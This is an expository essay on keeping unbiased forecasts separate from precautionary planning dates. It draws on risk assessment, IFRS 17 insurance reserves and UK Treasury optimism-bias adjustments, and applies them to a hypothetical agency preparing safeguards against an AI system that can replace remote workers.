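Choosing the option with the lower upper bound can even increase the expected harm. Suppose someone must be exposed to one of two chemicals. One carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer each year. The other is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that its yearly risk is 1 in 1,000. Its upper bound is ten times as high as the first chemical's risk, yet its expected risk is

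5% × 1/1,000 = 1 in 20,000,

which is half as high. Being averse to risk is no reason to choose the first chemical, because the person either gets cancer or doesn't, and the second makes it less likely.

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted assessors to say how likely each estimate was to be right, and officials to use the average. If there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the average is about 2 in 100,000, which is a fifth of the cautious estimate but nearly twice the more likely one. The agency's forecaster did the same when she averaged 20% and 40%.

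People who dread cancer more than other causes of death can still give it extra weight when they decide what to regulate. Nichols and Zeckhauser compare this to choosing between two reading programs, one of which works better for poor students. A school that cares most about those students should value their progress more highly, without exaggerating how well the program works. Omar follows the same principle when he assigns a greater loss to being late and leaves the forecast unchanged.

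### Were the estimates too cautious?

In *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits*, a paper for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, Belzer (2012) compared some standard assumptions with measurements. Many assessments assumed that people stay in the same home for 70 years, but the average is 12. Assuming that people are exposed to outdoor air all day overstates their time outside about fivefold. Together, these two assumptions would multiply an estimate by about 30.

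That figure probably overstates the error. Outdoor pollution also gets into houses. And when a family moves out after 12 years, another usually moves in, so the 70-year assumption exaggerates the risk to one resident much more than it exaggerates the number of cancers in the neighborhood.

In *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), the risk assessor Adam Finkel challenged critics who said the estimates were generally too high. His later Discover article *Who's Exaggerating?*, written while he was director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, questioned Congress's view that risk experts are overcautious. He pointed out that newer hazards, such as chemicals seeping into groundwater, are often no less serious than the burning rivers and thick smog of earlier decades but are harder to measure, so great uncertainty about a risk does not mean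 that the risk is small.

A high percentile is not always a cautious estimate either, because, as Belzer acknowledges, the 95th percentile of an extremely skewed distribution can be lower than the mean. For a lognormal distribution, this happens when the 95th percentile is more than about 220 times the median. If it were 1,000 times the median, the mean would be nearly seven times the 95th percentile. A regulator who used the 95th percentile would then be less cautious than one who followed Nichols and Zeckhauser's advice to use the mean.

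Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* reports that the new risk estimates proposed in the 1980s for particular substances, including arsenic and dioxin, were all lower than the old ones, generally by a factor of about ten. The old estimates may have been too high, but the same pattern would be likely if the reviewers, like the forecaster who checked only late dates, had mainly reexamined estimates they suspected were too high.

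### When nobody has a best estimate

In *Good Science, Bad Regulation, and Toxic Risk Assessment* (1988), the lawyer Howard Latin argued that policy should play a role in the risk estimates themselves, because science was often too weak to produce a neutral figure. Estimates of the risk from saccharin, an artificial sweetener, differed by a factor of more than a million. The choice of estimate could decide whether a substance counted as safe, whatever safety standard regulators then applied. Latin thought that the likely social consequences should influence this choice, and that regulators should explain and debate it in public.

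A scientist who lacks evidence can withhold judgment, but a regulator who does so leaves people exposed to the hazard. Latin therefore thought that demanding "good science" before acting favored whoever benefited from the existing rules. He also found that assessors, without explaining why, made cautious assumptions on some questions and used their best guess, or whatever was cheapest or most convenient, on others.

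McGarity (1986) similarly wrote in *Risk and Trust* that an assessor's "professional judgment" is often an opinion about the best policy. He pointed out that the National Research Council's report recognized a policy element in risk assessment and listed more than three pages of debatable assumptions.

Latin and McGarity show that a complete separation is unrealistic, but this is a poor reason to add more caution to the estimates. Latin complained that officials and the public could not see the policy choices built into the estimates. Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that at several steps nobody could objectively say how likely each estimate was to be right. They thought the only solution, until the science improved, was to ask multiple experts for their subjective probabilities.

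AI forecasters already work this way, and their uncertainty about dates is much smaller than a millionfold. The agency's 10% and 90% dates are 2.5 and about 25 years away, a tenfold difference. Latin's objection is more troubling for the cost ratio, the other half of the calculation. Omar may say that being late is four times as bad as being early because he expects each unprotected year to cause $4 billion in damage, while maintaining unused safeguards costs $1 billion. Those are factual predictions that Ruth could challenge with evidence. Or he may expect equal costs in dollars but think that harm to people who never agreed to the risk should count four times as much as money spent on safeguards. Ruth could not refute that judgment with a track record. If Omar gives only the ratio, nobody can tell how much of it is a forecast.

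## How to report a forecast and a planning date together

After correcting for past errors, the agency's median forecast is six years. With a cost ratio of four, its planning date is 2.8 years away. An official who sees only one of these figures may take it for the other, so the agency needs to publish both and show how it got from one to the other.

Insurance companies do something similar in their accounts. They estimate how much they will pay in claims and add an amount for the risk that claims will turn out higher.

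### What insurers have to show

Under the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 17 Insurance Contracts* (2017), an international accounting standard, an insurer starts with an unbiased estimate of its future cash flows, meaning the probability-weighted average of all possible amounts. It then calculates a separate risk adjustment, the compensation it requires for bearing uncertainty about how much it will pay and when. It must also disclose the confidence level that the adjustment corresponds to. A 75% level means a 75% chance that claims will not exceed the estimate and the adjustment combined.

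Suppose two insurers each think that their claims follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £12 million. (The figures are invented, and they leave out discounting and unearned profit, which the standard also covers.)

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | £100 million | £96 million |
| Risk adjustment | £8 million | £12 million |
| Total | £108 million | £108 million |
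| Confidence level | 75% | 84% |

Insurer B expects lower claims than the other company and is more cautious about them, but a reader who saw only the totals would think the two companies agreed.

The International Accounting Standards Board, which wrote the standard, had heard arguments for reporting a single figure, such as the most likely outcome or an amount that would probably be sufficient. In its *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS 17 Insurance Contracts* (2017), the board replies that readers learn more from an estimate that covers the full range of outcomes and their probabilities. Those probabilities should be "neither conservative nor optimistic", and an insurer should not adjust them to reach a result it has already chosen or to influence what people do. Omar would break that rule if he gave the agency Ruth's median to make it start sooner.

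The board also thought that insurers would be more likely to notice changes if they estimated claims separately from risk. Likewise, forecasters who have already shortened their median to be safe may not notice when new evidence justifies the shorter figure.

Critics objected that nobody could check a risk adjustment afterwards. Over time, an insurer can compare outcomes with the probabilities it gave, but that comparison can't show whether it chose the right percentile. Some also feared that the adjustment would let bias back into the accounts. The board still kept the adjustment, because a separate figure at least shows how burdensome the insurer considers the risk.

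The adjustment depends on each company's aversion to risk, so two companies may choose different amounts for similar contracts. The board therefore wanted companies to disclose confidence levels. It admitted that the levels might not be directly comparable and are less useful when the distribution isn't a bell curve, as is often the case in insurance. But they are relatively easy to explain.

The agency's 20% serves the same purpose and has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show how late the safeguards might be. Under the corrected forecast, if the system arrives before the planning date, it will arrive about a year before that date on average. The agency should report that figure too.

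### Separating a correction from a reserve

IFRS 17 requires an unbiased estimate but not a separate figure for the correction that removed the bias. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to assessing spending proposals, requires officials to adjust explicitly for optimism bias. This is planners' tendency to expect lower costs, larger benefits and faster completion than they get. Officials should base the adjustment on the average error in their organization's past forecasts, or in those of similar organizations.

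A method called reference class forecasting does this by using the results of similar projects that have already finished. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes its first practical use, in 2004, to estimate the cost of a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The base estimate was £255 million. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives the calculation for the 50% estimate:

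1.4 × £255 million = £357 million.

This is the amount that the project had an even chance of exceeding. An 80% estimate is the amount that a project has an 80% chance of staying within. To find one, reviewers look for the overrun that only a fifth of similar projects exceeded. If that overrun were 60%, the tram's 80% estimate would be 1.6 × £255 million = £408 million. (The 60% is invented.)

The £102 million between the base estimate and the 50% estimate is a correction, because projects like this usually cost more than planners expect. The £51 million between the 50% and 80% estimates is a precaution. A cautious city would want a reserve like this even if its planners had never shown any bias. Ruth argues for the correction and Omar for the precaution.

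Under the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), planners add an uplift for optimism when they judge whether a project is worth its cost, but they set a reserve using a risk assessment that lists possible problems with their costs and probabilities. A single project might hold a reserve that covers the average cost of those problems, while the organization in charge of many projects holds enough for an 80% chance of staying within budget.

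The recommended uplift for a rail project falls from 56% at the first stage of planning to 33% and then 30%, because planners come to understand more of the risks themselves. The agency should likewise shrink its correction as its forecasters learn from their mistakes. But it has only a short list of AI milestones to learn from, while the department's uplifts come from a study that used data from 2,522 transport projects. Flyvbjerg also warns that comparable cases are harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. The agency gave its record only half weight for reasons like these.

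The Treasury's accounting partly mixes the two adjustments. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a £100 million construction project starts with a 66% uplift, or £66 million. Planners then spend £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million. The project's cost rises to £110 million and the uplift falls to £36 million, which becomes the contingency, an allowance for the remaining risks. Reducing the uplift is sensible, since planners would otherwise count the same risk twice. But the £36 million figure doesn't separate the project's probable overspend from protection against bad luck. The 66% was also the upper end of the Treasury's standard range, so it may have included some caution from the start.

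### The agency's report

The agency can avoid this by putting the correction and the precaution on separate lines. In the next table, it defines "nearly all" remote workers as 99% of them and bases its cost ratio on expected costs in dollars.

| Item | What the agency reports | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | An AI system that can replace 99% of remote workers, assuming no new restrictions on AI development | A decision to prepare for a weaker system, or a new law |
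| Original forecast | 10% by 2.5 years, 20% by 3.75, 50% by 8, 90% by about 25 | New evidence about AI progress |
| Correction | Multiply every wait by 0.75, because past milestones took half as long as forecast and the record gets half weight | More results, or evidence that the forecasters have already allowed for their errors |
| Corrected forecast | 10% by 1.9 years, 20% by 2.8, 50% by 6, 90% by about 19 | A change in the original forecast or the correction |
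| Cost ratio | 4 to 1: the public suffers $4 billion of harm for each year the safeguards are late, and taxpayers pay $1 billion for each year they are early | Better estimates of the harm or the upkeep |
| Planning date | 2.8 years, with a 20% chance that the system arrives first | A change in the corrected forecast or the cost ratio |
| Earliest possible date | 3 years if work starts today, with a 22% chance that the system arrives first | A faster way to build the safeguards |

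Ruth and Omar can now disagree about particular lines. If someone shows that the forecasters had already corrected themselves, the agency should change 0.75 to 1. The median then returns to eight years and the planning date to 3.75, but the cost ratio stays at four. If upkeep turns out to cost $2 billion a year, the ratio falls to two and the planning date moves to about 4.1 years, but the median stays at six.

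The three years needed to build the safeguards are also a forecast, so the Green Book's warning that projects usually take longer than planners expect applies here too. If similar projects had typically taken a third longer than planned, the agency should expect to need four years, and would then face about a 33% chance that the system arrives first. The agency may therefore have to shorten its AI forecast and lengthen the forecast for its own work.

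The cost ratio would need more explanation if it included a moral judgment. Suppose the agency expected only $2 billion of harm a year, but doubled this because the public never agreed to bear the risk. In a similar case, the Treasury lets officials give more weight to money that goes to poorer households, so that £1 for a group with half the national median income counts as about £2.46, but they must show the weighted and unweighted results together. The agency could do the same by reporting an unweighted ratio of two with a planning date of 4.1 years, and a weighted ratio of four with a planning date of 2.8 years.

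Separate lines also let readers see why a planning date has changed. Suppose a revised report moves the date from 2.8 years to 2.1. The forecasters may have cut their median from six years to 4.5, or the planners may have raised the cost ratio from four to seven. The reported chance of arrival within five years would be 55% in the first case and still 42% in the second. IFRS 17 requires insurers to give a reason for each change in their methods, and the agency should do the same.

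Insurers must also compare the claims they have paid with their earlier estimates, in some cases going back ten years. The agency can publish a similar record for milestones that AI has reached or missed, and score the original and corrected forecasts separately. If a milestone with the same probabilities arrived within five years, the original 30% would get a Brier score of 0.49 and the corrected 42% would get 0.34, where lower is better. If it didn't, the scores would be 0.09 and 0.18. The agency would need to average the scores over many milestones to tell whether the correction was improving the forecasts.

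The planning date should not be scored this way. If the system arrives in six years, the agency will have been ready early, but it never predicted arrival in 2.8 years. The accounting board likewise says that an insurer's estimate isn't an error merely because the final claims differ from the estimated average.

### What AI forecasters already separate

AI Futures Project already reports several of these items. After newspapers confused its modes with its medians, it published tables with columns for the most likely year, the median, and the date its model gives when every setting is at its median. Separate rows show the model's results and each forecaster's overall judgment, which allows for things the model leaves out. The labels remove an ambiguity that was already present in the AI 2027 scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said one could debate whether the scenario's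 "most likely" dates were medians or modes.

Adjusting a model's forecast to reach an overall judgment resembles the agency's correction, but it relies more on the forecaster's reasoning than on a measured record. It can also move some milestones later and others earlier. In January 2026, Lifland's median for an automated coder was about 1.5 years later than his model's. His median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 1.5 years earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. A table showing only his final dates would have hidden both adjustments.

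In the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a third forecaster, Brendan, lowered the probabilities the model gave him for an automated coder. He changed the chance from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. He thought the model's figures were too confident, partly because of factors that nobody had identified. Kokotajlo moved the model's date only one month earlier and became slightly more confident, because three methods of forecasting the milestone had given similar answers.

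The update also fixed an inconsistency in how the forecasts were defined. The group's supplementary materials had implied that its dates allowed for delays such as government intervention, but some of its forecasters had assumed no such delays. AI Futures Project now forecasts when each milestone would arrive if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible.

A planner who uses such a forecast has to add the chance of a slowdown. The agency's 42% for the next five years likewise assumes no new restrictions. If there were a one-in-four chance of restrictions that would delay the system beyond five years, the overall chance would be

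0.75 × 42% = about 31%.

That is almost the same as the uncorrected 30%, but for a different reason. An agency that published only the final figure might seem to have rejected Ruth's correction.

The group's tables have no column for a planning date or a cost ratio, which makes sense for forecasters whose readers have different costs. But the group also says people should prepare for AGI to arrive soon. The tables don't show how likely an early arrival must be before a government should be ready for it, so each reader has to decide that.

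### One number in the headline

A journalist with room for one number will report only one, however many the agency publishes. AI Futures Project's labels didn't stop newspapers from attributing Lifland's results to Kokotajlo. Changing the website's default settings probably helped more than another label would have, because many people read only what appears first.

The agency should therefore write the sentence it wants people to quote, such as "There is an even chance that the system will arrive within six years, and we are starting work now because it could come much sooner." A headline writer could accurately shorten this to "Agency prepares for early AI." Someone could still write "Agency expects AI in 2.8 years," but anyone could correct that by pointing to the first half of the sentence.

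The planning date should never appear without its probability. "Ready in 2.8 years (20% chance of earlier arrival)" is clumsy, but if an official copies the whole phrase into a spreadsheet, the next reader can't easily mistake the date for a median. A reader of AI Futures Project's post suggested that forecasters use words for probabilities more consistently. That would help where a percentage won't fit, if the agency published its definitions.

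### When the cost ratio is a guess

Many people will doubt the figure of four. The accounting board faced the same doubts about risk adjustments, for which no single well-defined method exists. Leaving the ratio out wouldn't remove the guess. Given a forecast and losses that grow steadily with time, any planning date implies some ratio, even if that date is the median.

The Green Book recommends finding an assumption's switching value, the point at which a different choice becomes better. The agency can be ready in three years at the earliest, and the corrected forecast gives a 22% chance of arrival by then. Starting today is therefore best for any ratio above

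0.78 / 0.22 = about 3.5.

An official who thinks the ratio is two would prefer a planning date 4.1 years from now, which means waiting about 13 months to start. But even if she is right, starting today raises the expected loss by only about 3%.

The correction also has a switching value. With a cost ratio of four, the agency should start today if it multiplies its waits by 0.8 or less, which means giving its record at least 40% weight. It chose 50%, which is close enough to 40% that the case for starting today is not secure. With no correction, it could wait nine months. The report should include this switching value, because a reader might otherwise assume that only the cost ratio was in doubt.

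A ratio can also leave out rare catastrophes. The Treasury warns that confidence intervals and high percentiles often fail to capture rare events with extreme costs, such as a pandemic. If the agency thinks an early arrival might cause a catastrophe within days, it should describe that possibility and its estimated probability in the report. If it raised the ratio from four to ten without explanation, readers could not check its reasoning.

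### If readers ignore the caution

An official who reads that the median is six years away may decide that the safeguards can wait. A forecaster who expects this might be tempted to report three years instead. The accounting board prohibits adjusting probabilities to influence behavior, but the forecaster's worry is reasonable because people do ignore unwelcome figures.

Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was once on a team developing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they needed 18 to 30 months. A curriculum expert on the team then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

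The agency can make its advice harder to ignore by stating the expected cost of ignoring it. Under the corrected forecast, being ready in six years has an expected cost of about $9.7 billion, compared with $7.2 billion for being ready in 2.8 years. An official who prefers six years would have to explain why she thinks the later date is worth an extra $2.5 billion in expected cost, or which estimates she rejects.

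A rule can also give an adjustment more force than a warning does. In 2003 the British Treasury told departments that future funding for large projects would depend on valid adjustments for optimism. The agency's government could similarly require any department that plans for a later date to publish its own cost ratio. For the tram, the corrected estimate alone prompted a re-evaluation of the project.

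People can take background figures into account and still adjust their predictions too little. In one study that Flyvbjerg describes, new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of the others in their subject. Researchers asked a second group about their own and their classmates' entrance scores before asking for the same prediction. The second group's average was 20% lower, but the students were still overconfident. They were judging themselves and had no official advice, so the result is only a rough guide to how officials would use a forecast.

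The agency could test its report before publishing it. It could give half of a group of officials the full table and the rest only the planning date, then ask everyone for the chance of arrival within five years. The right answer is 42%, but someone who mistook the planning date of 2.8 years for the median and assumed the usual spread would say about 74%. The agency could also ask when work on the safeguards should begin. If the officials with the full table gave the right probability but wanted to wait until year three, they would have understood the forecast but ignored the advice, and the agency would need to explain the consequences of delay more clearly.
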